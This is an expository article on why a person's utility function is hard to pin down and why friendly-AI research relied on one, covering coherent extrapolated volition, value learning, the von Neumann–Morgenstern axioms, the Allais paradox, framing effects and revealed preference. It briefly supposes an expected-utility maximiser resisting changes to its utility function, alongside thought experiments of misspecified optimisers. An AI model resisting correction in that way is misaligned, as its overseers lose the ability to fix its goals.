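# Why a person's utility function is hard to determine, and why friendly AI was thought to need it

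## What friendly AI needs a utility function for

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a very capable artificial intelligence whose goals reliably serve human values. Yudkowsky and his colleagues worked on the idea in the 2000s at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Much of their thinking centred on utility functions. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and an agent that has one prefers the action with the highest expected number. An AI with the right utility function would steer the world towards what people would want on reflection, but nobody has a general method for working out how to rank possible worlds from people's statements, choices or brains.

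On the AI's side the procedure is simple to state. For each action it could take, an expected-utility maximiser multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

The agent then takes the action *a* with the largest sum. For a friendly AI, each *w* is a world-state, a complete description of the world. Where time matters, *w* has to be a complete history, because a snapshot of the world doesn't show whether somebody kept a promise.

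This design separates the agent's beliefs, which go into P, from its goals, which go into U. A designer can therefore read U, ask which world-state would score highest, and object before anyone switches the system on. A machine whose goals are spread across its habits has no such function to read. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, written at MIRI, concluded that a goal system has to be explicit to be safe. The design also had a theoretical motive. In *AI Alignment*, a 2016 MIRI talk, Yudkowsky started from the claim that coherent decisions imply a utility function: if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms of consistency, it behaves as if it were maximising one, whether or not its designer put it there.

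An AI that rewrites its own code also needs goals that survive the rewriting. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) listed this among the requirements for friendly AI, along with choosing something nice for the AI to do and finding a form for its goals that wouldn't lead it to wipe out humanity by accident. He thought the last was the hardest, and that choosing what the AI should do was about midway in difficulty between the other two.

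### Wants, choices and happiness

Yudkowsky explained what he meant by wanting with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's stated preference, the one he reports, is for box A. If he also takes box A, then his revealed preference, the one an observer infers from his choice, is for box A too.

Suppose Fred's utility is 1 for the diamond and 0 for an empty box, and he thinks there is a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A. Box A then has an expected utility of 0.7 and box B has 0.3, so Fred maximizes his expected utility by choosing A. His words and his choice agree, but an AI that concluded from them that he values box A would be wrong. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, where the diamond actually is.

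Later researchers haven't always distinguished between these notions. The review *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* covers 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of these papers don't define values and use "preferences" in their place.

Utility in this sense also differs from happiness, because it is a position in a ranking, and a person can rank highly things that bring no pleasure or that happen after their death. Muehlhauser and Helm asked what a powerful machine that followed its instructions literally would do if somebody equated the two. According to the neuroscience they cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. A machine built to maximise pleasure could restructure human brains to apply the strongest possible gloss to one easily arranged experience, such as lying immobile on the ground. Most people would rank that world near the bottom,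 which suggests that pleasure isn't the only thing they value.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Fred needs only one fact to correct his mistake about the boxes, but he would need to learn far more to say what he would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. Yudkowsky made Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, so Fred would need years of education before he could answer. He would also have to settle moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask.

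Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for such cases. The AI should act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, where those wants agree. With better knowledge, Fred would choose box B instead of box A. The clause about the people we wish we were covers harder cases. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but he is acting from hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided on it.

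The AI first has to represent what one person wants, using either a full readout of the person's brain or an approximate model of their mind. It then extrapolates what the person would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Yudkowsky's ideal was to reach into the mind, insert new knowledge, have the person sit and think for a year, and watch how their opinions developed over fifty years of growing up. A real system would only approximate the result. He had little more than a placeholder for the procedure itself, which he called the "dynamic" and described as "something complicated".

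Next the AI combines the extrapolated wants of different people. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, self-contradictory one held by 60%, and it should take less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Yudkowsky made these rules provisional before he finished the essay. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the explanatory site Arbital, illustrates the intended result. If nearly everyone, after extrapolation, wants not to be turned into paperclips, the AI should prevent it. The AI should leave pizza toppings alone, since people might never agree on them.

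Finally, the AI acts on the combined result. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point. The AI would first work out what humanity wants an AI to be, and might then replace itself with something else or shut down. If humanity's wants proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly and safely. The Arbital account is even more cautious. It recommends CEV only to designers who already know how to give an AI a very complicated goal, and it recommends building a more limited AI first.

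Each step takes its input from the one before, so a mistake about what one person wants carries into every later step. People disagree about whether the first step must produce a finished utility function or only a model of a mind.

By the early 2010s, researchers at MIRI had described a problem with the natural approach to friendly AI, which is to give a powerful AI a utility function that represents an extrapolation of what humans want. The problem is that humans don't seem to have a coherent utility function from which to extrapolate. Muehlhauser and Helm pointed to experiments in which people's choices depend on the wording of the options, and asked how anyone could extract from the brain's tangled valuation processes a coherent set of values that extrapolates to a unique result.

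Economists and computer scientists had working methods, called choice modelling and preference elicitation, for fitting utility functions to people's choices and stated preferences. These methods cover only narrow ranges of preferences, typically those relevant to a single decision-support system. A function that ranks a traveller's train connections by price and duration may be quite accurate, but it doesn't assign a utility to a world without trains or travellers.

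### Why designers did not write the function down

A designer who writes the utility function by hand can leave out values without noticing. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky (2007) described repeatedly meeting people who thought they had found the one simple function a superintelligence would need. One such proposal is to maximise complexity. When asked what would happen to a mother's love for her child, its defender answers that the relationship is very complex, so the AI would encourage it. But the AI would look for anything more complex, and there is no reason to expect the result to include mothers. The defender expects the AI to encourage parental love because he already values it, but his function doesn't include that value.

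Yudkowsky held that human beings have a great many values, "a thousand shards of desire", and that nobody derives the love of a child from a more basic principle. These values therefore have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that the shortest program able to reproduce them is long. He compared squeezing them into a simple function to compressing a large computer file down to 10 bits. Because a brain is finite, some finite description of its judgements exists, but a programmer is unlikely to produce it.

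Muehlhauser and Helm came to a similar conclusion through a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie says it will return in fifty years for a set of consistent moral principles, which you must provide and which it will enforce literally and permanently throughout the universe. If the principle is to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running one blissful experience in a loop. Minimising suffering is easier, since the genie can painlessly kill everyone. If you ask it to satisfy human desires, it may find it easier to rewire people to be content lying on the ground than to build the utopia they wanted. A rule against harming humans would still need a definition of "harm", which raises the same problem.

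They called these cases intuition pumps and conceded that they hadn't shown every moral theory to fail in this way. Their argument rests mainly on the fact that philosophers have proposed moral theories for over two thousand years, and others have kept finding cases in which following each theory would mean doing something repugnant. That is decent evidence against any short list proposed so far, but weaker evidence that no one could ever write an adequate one.

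The genie also shows why a small error might matter so much. Yudkowsky imagined human drives as a sum of components, U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅. A designer who gives the machine ten commandments transfers at best rough copies of the first ten components. Their inaccuracy matters less than the omission of the other 235. The machine gives those no weight, so it will give up any amount of them for the slightest gain on the first ten.

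The same error in a utility function can do more damage when the optimiser is stronger, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide between safety (*s*) and liberty (*l*), and a person's true utility is √s + √l. The best division is 50 and 50, which gives a utility of about 14.14. If the optimiser's function leaves out liberty, a weak optimiser that can shift only 5 units from liberty to safety lowers the true utility to about 14.12, which hardly anyone would notice. A strong optimiser shifts everything to safety and lowers it to 10.

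The kind of error matters too. If the designer remembers liberty but weights safety 10% too heavily, even the strong optimiser settles at roughly 55 and 45, and the true total is about 14.13. So small errors are not always catastrophic. The dangerous errors in this example are omissions and crude stand-ins for what people care about, and a designer working from a short list is likely to make them. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI trained to make humans smile, which might end up with a utility function that tiny smiley faces satisfy, and cover the solar system with them.

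Correcting the function afterwards may be impossible. An expected-utility maximiser with a fixed utility function will resist attempts to change that function, because a future in which it has a different function scores lower on its current one.

### Learning the function from people

Machine-learning systems can reliably pick out cats in photographs after seeing enough examples, even though no one can write down rules for doing so. Machines might learn human values the same way. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, considered this perhaps the best hope, because the values seem too complex to program directly.

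The project was later called ambitious value learning. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defined it as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI to maximise. The function may depend on history, and it has to capture what people care about well enough for an AI to serve them better than they could serve themselves. This last requirement separates it from imitation, which can at best match human performance.

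Ambitious value learning contrasts with a humbler aim, narrow value learning, which Paul Christiano described in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. A narrow learner finds out that its user is trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and helps with that. An ambitious one learns the user's preferences over very long-term outcomes, so that it could keep pursuing the user's goals after the user had died. Christiano doubted that people have a unified "what I want" in many of the areas this would have to cover, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) adds the related worry that people haven't developed criteria for judging situations that no human has yet encountered.

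To make the problem as easy as possible, Shah assumed unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including the power to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. If human behaviour doesn't determine a utility function even under these assumptions, better engineering won't help. Shah expected the project to be difficult and thought it was probably the wrong thing to aim for. A commenter objected that someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so the simulated lives might not reveal any one person's utility function. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now and adding experiences, but he granted that anyone who takes the objection seriously has good reason to give up the search for a true human utility function.

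In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that specifying human values had turned out to be easier than MIRI's researchers had expected. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally followed the intention behind an instruction. Barnett suggested that people could soon ask a later model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as the value function. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never thought it hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into the machine's preferences.

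Barnett had not claimed to solve that part, so the two were partly arguing about different problems. He has a good case on the narrower problem of writing values down, since GPT-4 could sort outcomes described to it in a way that no one could have programmed by hand. But his standard was the judgement of an average human, and CEV calls for what people would want after learning and thinking much more. A model that answers as an ordinary person would helps build a utility function only to the extent that ordinary people's answers contain one.

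## Asking people what they prefer

In 1947, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the exact conditions a person's preferences must meet for a utility function to exist. Their theorem also provides a method for finding the function by asking the person questions. But experiments have repeatedly shown that people's preferences violate these conditions, and researchers still disagree about whether people would want to correct those preferences.

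### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson presents the axioms, or conditions on preferences, roughly as follows.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
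- Transitivity: if the person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that they like exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if the person likes A at least as much as B, they also like a gamble between A and C at least as much as the same gamble between B and C, whatever C is.

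Stefánsson adds that only the final probabilities may matter, not the number of steps that lead to them, a condition that people often forget. For example, a prize for three heads in a row must be worth as much as the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight.

If someone's preferences satisfy all this, that person has a utility function *u* and prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility:

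EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a utility function as representing a person's preferences. The theorist derives the numbers from the preferences, so the person needn't have any numbers in mind or calculate anything.

The function is also unique except for its origin and unit of measurement (Mongin 2018, *The Allais Paradox*). If *u* fits a person's preferences, so does 100*u* + 32, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both fit the same temperatures. So it is meaningless to call one outcome twice as good as another, though the gap between two outcomes can be twice as large as the gap between two others. The theorem also provides no way to compare one person's numbers with someone else's, which an AI would need if it had to weigh different people's wants against each other.

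### Finding a utility with the standard gamble

The free origin and unit make the measurement easy to set up. Suppose Ines might get a post abroad that she badly wants, keep her present job, or lose her job, and she ranks the outcomes in that order. The interviewer sets the post abroad at 1 and unemployment at 0. He then asks whether she would rather keep her present job for certain or take a gamble with probability *p* of the post abroad and 1 − *p* of unemployment. At *p* = 0.95 she takes the gamble, and at *p* = 0.5 she refuses. By narrowing the range he finds that she is indifferent at *p* = 0.7, so

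u(present job) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

This procedure is called the standard gamble. If Ines is indifferent at *p* = 0.4 when the certain option is part-time work, then part-time work has a utility of 0.4.

The interviewer can now predict answers to questions he hasn't asked. An equal chance of the post abroad and part-time work has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, so Ines should like it exactly as much as her present job. A designer of friendly AI needs predictions like this, since nobody can ask a person about every situation the AI will face. The predictions also test the method, because if Ines much prefers her present job to that gamble, no utility function fits all three of her answers.

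Each axiom supports part of the procedure. Without completeness, Ines might have no answer to give. Continuity guarantees that a point of indifference exists. Many people believe they violate continuity, saying they would not accept any risk of death, however small, for any chance of winning £10. Stefánsson points out that they would presumably cross the street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death. So where continuity is concerned, what people say may be a poor guide to what they prefer.

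The independence axiom lets the interviewer replace the present job with the number 0.7 inside any larger gamble. It has caused more trouble than any other axiom.

Even if Ines were perfectly consistent, she could not answer enough questions to rank possible worlds one at a time. If a hundred yes-or-no features described a world, there would be about 10³⁰ possible worlds, and each would need its own gamble. The designer would therefore have to assume that features contribute to utility separately, or combine in some other simple pattern. But features may not contribute separately. The post abroad, for example, may be worth much more to Ines if her family can come too.

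People who have tried to find their utility functions by questioning themselves have made little progress. *How to determine your utility function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends imagining whole histories of the world, asking which would be better news, and checking the preferences against the axioms. Its author arrived at a sum of things he valued, such as other people's lives, happiness, fun and freedom, with extra weight for those close to him and a large penalty for human extinction. He admitted that the list wasn't quantitative and that he hadn't defined any of its terms. He also recalled an earlier thread inviting readers to post their utility functions, and said that basically no one had any idea what theirs were.

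### The Allais paradox

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that challenges independence. Each choice involves a random draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

People choose between A and B, and then between C and D. Many take A, because it makes them rich for certain, and D, because the chances of winning in C and D are almost the same and D has a much bigger prize. Suppose they have a utility function. Preferring A to B means that

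u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

Preferring D to C means that

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100)

The two results contradict each other, so no utility function over these amounts of money fits both choices. The table shows why independence is the axiom they violate. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so under independence they shouldn't affect either choice. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D.

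The same contradiction affects the standard gamble. If u(0) is 0 and u(500) is 1, preferring A to B requires a utility for 100 million above 10/11, or about 0.91, while preferring D to C requires a utility below 10/11. An interviewer who offers the 100 million as a certainty, as the standard gamble always does, will therefore get a higher number than one who offers it as a chance.

Mongin argues that economists have misremembered the purpose of Allais's paradox. From the late 1970s they mostly treated it as evidence about how real people behave. Allais had meant it as an argument about the "rational man", and thought that a prudent person could choose A and D with good reason. The statistician Leonard Savage, who was building his own theory of expected utility, also chose A and D when Allais put the problem to him. On reflection he switched from D to C and said he had corrected an error.

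### Answers that depend on the question

Allais's two questions offer different lotteries, but other experiments have changed people's answers while keeping the options the same. In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked about 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds, and then to choose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. They asked a second group of about the same size to imagine receiving 2,000, and then to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the group that could gain, 84% took the certain option, compared with 31% in the group that could lose.

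In a later experiment, Tversky and Kahneman used lives instead of money. They told 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people, and 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 of them for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the safe one when it was described as letting 400 people die. A utility function over world-states cannot reproduce this pattern, because the world in which 200 people live is the world in which 400 die. Their paper *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* notes that expected utility theory began as a model of an idealised decision-maker, not as a description of real people.

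The preference people express can also depend on whether they choose between options or price them. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments in which people chose between two bets and later priced each one separately. One bet in each pair had a high probability of winning, and the other had a larger prize. People who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one. For example, someone might choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $90, which are both worth $9 on average, but later ask $8 for the first and $15 for the second, so that the prices reverse the ranking given by the choice. The experiments varied whether people gave buying or selling prices, and whether they played the bets or earned an hourly wage.

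Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the reversals by how people arrive at a price. Someone naming a price for a bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it down to allow for the chance of not winning. If the adjustment is too small, a price that started at $90 stays too high. Psychologists call this anchoring. Someone choosing between two bets has no such number to start from, so the size of the prize has less influence. They concluded that the reversals violate every model of risky decision-making, but wrote that the behaviour need not be called irrational.

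### Badly measured or constructed

These results have two possible explanations. Ines may have a stable preference between any two options, but questions measure it badly, as a bathroom scale gives slightly different weights each time she steps on it. Or she may have no preference between many pairs of options until somebody asks, and then work one out from whatever the question brings to mind, so the question helps to construct the preference.

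Random error alone can't explain the reversals, because it would produce roughly as many in one direction as in the other, and prices lean towards the bet with the larger prize. But the reversals would make sense if people's answers measured a stable preference with a systematic bias. Nobody has a second, trusted measure of that preference to check the answers against. When choices and prices disagree, the prices, the choices or both may be biased, and asking the same questions again won't settle which.

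Some models lie between the two readings. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, another LessWrong post, describes decision field theory, in which the value of each outcome is fixed but a person's attention moves between outcomes during deliberation. Support for each option builds up, and the person chooses the first one to reach a threshold. The threshold is lower when there is less time or less at stake, and decisions then tend to favour the status quo. A person whose values haven't changed can therefore give different answers on different days. The post also suggests that even these values may not be fixed, since people come to value outcomes differently after living with them.

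The designer's task depends on which reading is right. If people have stable preferences and the questions are noisy, then more questions, varied wording and a good model of the errors bring the estimate closer to the person's real utility function. If the questions construct the preferences, more data only shows more exactly how people respond to each kind of question. In that case, a designer who picks the standard gamble over a list of prices has partly chosen the utility function, and an AI that can choose its own questions could steer people towards values that are easy to satisfy.

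Each reading may be right about some preferences and wrong about others. It's hard to believe that Ines constructs her preference for keeping her fingers only when somebody asks about it, or that she has always had an exact rate of exchange between wilderness and museums. The disease experiment suggests that importance alone doesn't make a preference stable, since its questions were about hundreds of lives, though imaginary ones.

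### Whether people accept the axioms once they understand them

One possible solution is to let people correct themselves. If they break an axiom through carelessness, as Savage thought he had, explaining the axiom should bring their answers into line with it. *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making* (Stanovich and West, 1999) calls this the understanding/acceptance principle, which holds that the better people understand a principle of good reasoning, the more they tend to follow it.

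Paul Slovic and Tversky tested the idea in 1974. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem. Those who broke independence then read an argument for obeying it, those who obeyed it read an argument in the style of Allais, and everyone chose again. This time, 17 of the 29 broke independence. In another experiment, 39 other people read and rated both arguments before making any choice. Their ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, but their choices mostly conformed to expected utility. So it seems to have mattered whether people first chose before or after thinking about the arguments. The samples were small and the choices hypothetical, and Slovic and Tversky drew no firm conclusion.

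Experimenters at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the 1974 test with 147 people who played for real money. At the start, 60 of them broke the principle behind the Allais table, that tickets with the same prize in both lotteries shouldn't matter. After each person had read an argument against their own pattern of choices, 32 people switched to obeying the principle and 33 switched to breaking it, which left 61 breaking it. Reflection changed many people's answers without making the group more consistent. Before the arguments, about as many people broke the principle in Allais's direction as in the opposite direction. Afterwards, 50 broke it in Allais's direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

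Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got results much closer to Savage's view. They asked people whether they wanted their choices to follow each of six axioms, including transitivity and independence. The answers had consequences, because an axiom that a person selected could be used to make a later choice for them. People were also offered deliberately bad rules, such as choosing C over A if they prefer A to B and B to C. They selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the bad rules about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to everything. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60% of subjects selected all six axioms.

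The same people then chose between lotteries, and those who had selected an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflicts and let them change whatever they liked. In 47% of the violations people changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom, and in 13% they gave up the axiom. They left just over a third of the conflicts unresolved, which means they still wanted both the axiom and the choices that broke it. People were less willing to change on the principle behind the Allais table. Only about a third of those who had selected it and then broken it revised their choices.

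Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the bad rules had made the real axioms look more attractive than they are. They left the bad rules out, and let everyone revise all their choices, including people who had never endorsed an axiom. They also picked lotteries that give people a reason to break the axioms. One of their problems looks like this, with prizes in euros:

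| Lottery | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| L2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

For any given amount, L1 is at least as likely as L2 to pay that much or more. Both have a 20% chance of paying €30, and L1 has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, against 58% for L2. But in the last column L1 pays nothing and L2 pays €30, so someone who dreads regretting their choice may prefer L2. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose L2.

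In the study by Herweg and colleagues, about a quarter of the cases clearly violated an axiom, and nearly 70% of those violations were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and didn't endorse the axiom at the end. The researchers could classify about half of their subjects. Of these, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke one only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one on purpose.

The two studies' results differ widely. When Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects resolved a violation, they did so by changing their lottery choices nearly four-fifths of the time (47 against 13). Some of the difference comes from the lotteries, which Herweg and colleagues chose because they tend to lead people to break the axioms, so the 52% figure doesn't estimate how many people reject the axioms in daily life. Still, a designer who treats every violation as an error would overrule at least some people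 who understand the axiom and don't want to follow it.

Even when people accept the axiom, treating violations as errors leaves another problem. A person who chose A and D can satisfy independence by switching to A and C, as Savage did, or to B and D, and the axiom doesn't determine which. The first switch puts the utility of 100 million above 10/11, and the second puts it below.

### Finer outcomes

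The philosopher John Broome has defended a different response, which is to describe the outcomes more finely. Somebody who draws ticket 1 gets nothing under either B or D, but only the person who chose B turned down a certain fortune. If these count as different outcomes, they can have different utilities. For example, if plain nothing has a utility of 0, nothing with regret −0.2, 100 million 0.9 and 500 million 1, then A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.899, while C scores 0.099 and D scores 0.1. Preferring A to B and D to C is then no longer contradictory.

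If any difference in circumstances can make a new outcome, a theorist can make any set of choices consistent, and the axioms no longer rule anything out. Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other. That seems sensible for regret, and it would stop a theorist from treating "200 people live" and "400 people die" as different outcomes. But it requires a judgement about which differences are worth caring about, which the designer was hoping to learn from people's answers.

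There is also a technical difficulty, because the theorem requires preferences over every lottery that can be formed from the outcomes, including one that always gives "nothing, with regret at having turned down a certain fortune". It's hard to say what Ines would be choosing if she chose that lottery over another.

A friendly AI's utility function already assigns values to whole histories of the world, so it can easily include regret. But including regret weakens the function's predictions. The interviewer could predict Ines's answer about the equal gamble only because he assumed that "present job" was the same outcome in every question. If the job's value depends on which options she turned down, each question may involve a new outcome, so her earlier answers may not constrain the next one.

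### Incomplete preferences

Completeness is also open to doubt. Stefánsson quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Aumann granted that the other axioms also describe real life inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. He thought a person asked about highly hypothetical situations might feel unable to reach an honest decision. The world-states that an AI could bring about a century from now are hypothetical in this way.

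A missing preference is different from indifference, and a small improvement to one option can distinguish them. Suppose Ines can't rank a world with more wilderness against a world with richer cities. If she were indifferent, adding a museum that she agrees improves the cities would make her prefer that world. If she still can't decide even with the museum, she wasn't indifferent.

Theorists can represent such a person with a set of utility functions instead of one. She prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. Two functions are enough for Ines:

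| World | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| More wilderness | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Richer cities | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Richer cities and a museum | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Both functions rank the museum world above the world with richer cities alone. They disagree about the wilderness, so she has no preference there.

A set of utility functions probably describes people better than a single function does, and an AI could still use it to rule out options that are worse on every function. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Against utility functions* noted that such partial preferences still put the possible actions into a partial order, though there may no longer be a best action. An AI that has to act would then need a further rule. If it weights Ines's two functions equally, wilderness wins with a score of 0.55, but if it gives the first function a quarter of the weight, wilderness scores 0.425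 and loses to the cities. Ines never supplied the weights, and even equal weighting has no fixed meaning, because the unit of each function is arbitrary.

### Money pumps

The best-known argument that people ought to have coherent preferences is the money pump. Suppose Ines prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She owns C. She should be willing to pay a dealer a pound to swap it for B, another pound to swap B for A, and another to swap A for C. She now has what she started with and is three pounds poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

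Preference reversals make a similar pump possible. The person in the example above priced the chance of $90 at $15 and the likely $10 at $8, but chose the likely $10 when offered both. A dealer can sell them the chance of $90 for $15, swap it for the likely $10, which they prefer, and buy that back for $8. The person has then lost $7 and holds no bet.

The argument works only if Ines trades on each preference separately, without looking ahead or remembering the last trade. A commenter on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* asked why the forum's readers hadn't grown rich by exploiting people this way, if people really lack utility functions. He answered that most people ignore clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick. That suspicion is a reasonable defence against dealers, but people can have it without having a utility function.

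A person with incomplete preferences faces a milder version of this problem. Ines might trade the museum world for the wilderness, and then the wilderness for the cities without the museum, because she has no preference against either trade. She would end up with something worse than she started with. She can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up, which doesn't require her to rank wilderness against cities.

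It isn't always clear whether someone's preferences are circular. Someone who has just eaten an apple may want an orange, and later want an apple again. A commenter on *Against utility functions* pointed out that preferences over whole histories can include this alternation without inconsistency. Another commenter there objected that money-pump examples are persuasive in large part because they are about money. A betting office that wants only to make money should avoid being pumped. But most people care about many things, so deciding whether going back and forth has left them worse off requires a further judgement about what is good for them.

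So the money pump gives people a reason to avoid certain patterns of trading, and gives designers a reason to build an AI that avoids them. It doesn't show that Ines already has a coherent ranking for the AI to copy. Suppose the argument persuades her to reverse one of her three preferences. If she reverses her preference for C over A, her ranking is A, B, C. If she reverses A over B, it is B, C, A, and if she reverses B over C, it is C, A, B. The dealer can't exploit any of these rankings, and each puts a different outcome first.

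## Watching what people choose

An observer could ignore what Ines says and watch what she does. In the best case for this method, she has a utility function and always picks the available option that ranks highest, so the observer has no errors to correct for. Even then, her behaviour fits many different utility functions, and some of them imply different conclusions about what an AI should do for her.

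### Purchases that fit a utility function

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that the theory of consumer demand should start from what people buy, because nobody can observe their satisfaction. If Ines buys one combination of coffee and cake when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the one she bought at least as much as the other. Economists call this approach revealed preference theory.

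| Week | Price of a coffee | Price of a cake | Ines buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 10 coffees, 5 cakes |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 5 coffees, 10 cakes |

In 1967 another economist, Sydney Afriat, published a theorem about which finite lists of purchases fit some utility function. If people always want more, a list fails to fit only when it contains a loop. In a loop, the person buys each basket when they could have afforded the next one, and buys the last when they could have afforded the first. At least once, the basket they passed over must also have been cheaper than the one they bought.

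Suppose Ines had bought 4 coffees and 8 cakes in week 1, and 8 coffees and 4 cakes in week 2. Each week, the other basket would have cost only £16, leaving her £4 to buy more, so no utility function fits those purchases. Her actual purchases, shown in the table, contain no loop because the other basket would have cost £25 each week, so at least one utility function fits them.

Many utility functions fit her choices. If *x* is the number of coffees and *y* the number of cakes, the product *xy* fits, because each week no basket she could afford had a higher product than the one she bought. The lower of *x* + 2*y* and 2*x* + *y* also fits. In week 1, a basket's price was *x* + 2*y*, so nothing she could afford scores above 20, and her basket scores exactly 20. The same reasoning works for week 2, when the price was 2*x* + *y*.

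These functions rank a basket of 7 coffees and 7 cakes differently. The product puts it below the basket from week 1, at 49 against 50, while the other function puts it above, at 21 against 20. The basket would have cost £21 in either week, so Ines never had the chance to choose it.

Afriat's proof includes a recipe for building such functions. Give each purchase *t*, with prices *pₜ* and basket *xₜ*, a utility *Uₜ* and a positive number *λₜ*, so that for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*

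Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

where the dot means adding up price times quantity over the goods. If the data contain no loop, such numbers exist, and the utility of any basket *x* can be the lowest value of Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all the purchases. Setting both utilities to 20 and both *λ*s to 1 gives the second function above. But with U₁ = 20 and the same *λ*s, U₂ can lie anywhere from 15 to 25, so the purchases don't even settle which of the two baskets Ines likes better.

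More weeks at different prices would narrow the range. But economists in this tradition have mostly asked whether a person's choices are consistent. They have done little to estimate which preference lies behind the choices, as Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) note in *Preference Identification*.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Many choices also change which options a person will have next. Computer scientists model such cases as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function R scores every step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy maximises the expected value of

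R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

This sum is a utility function over histories, and the reward function supplies it in instalments.

In reinforcement learning, a machine starts from the rewards and finds a good policy. Ng and Russell studied the reverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). An observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the person's policy, and looks for the reward functions that make the policy optimal.

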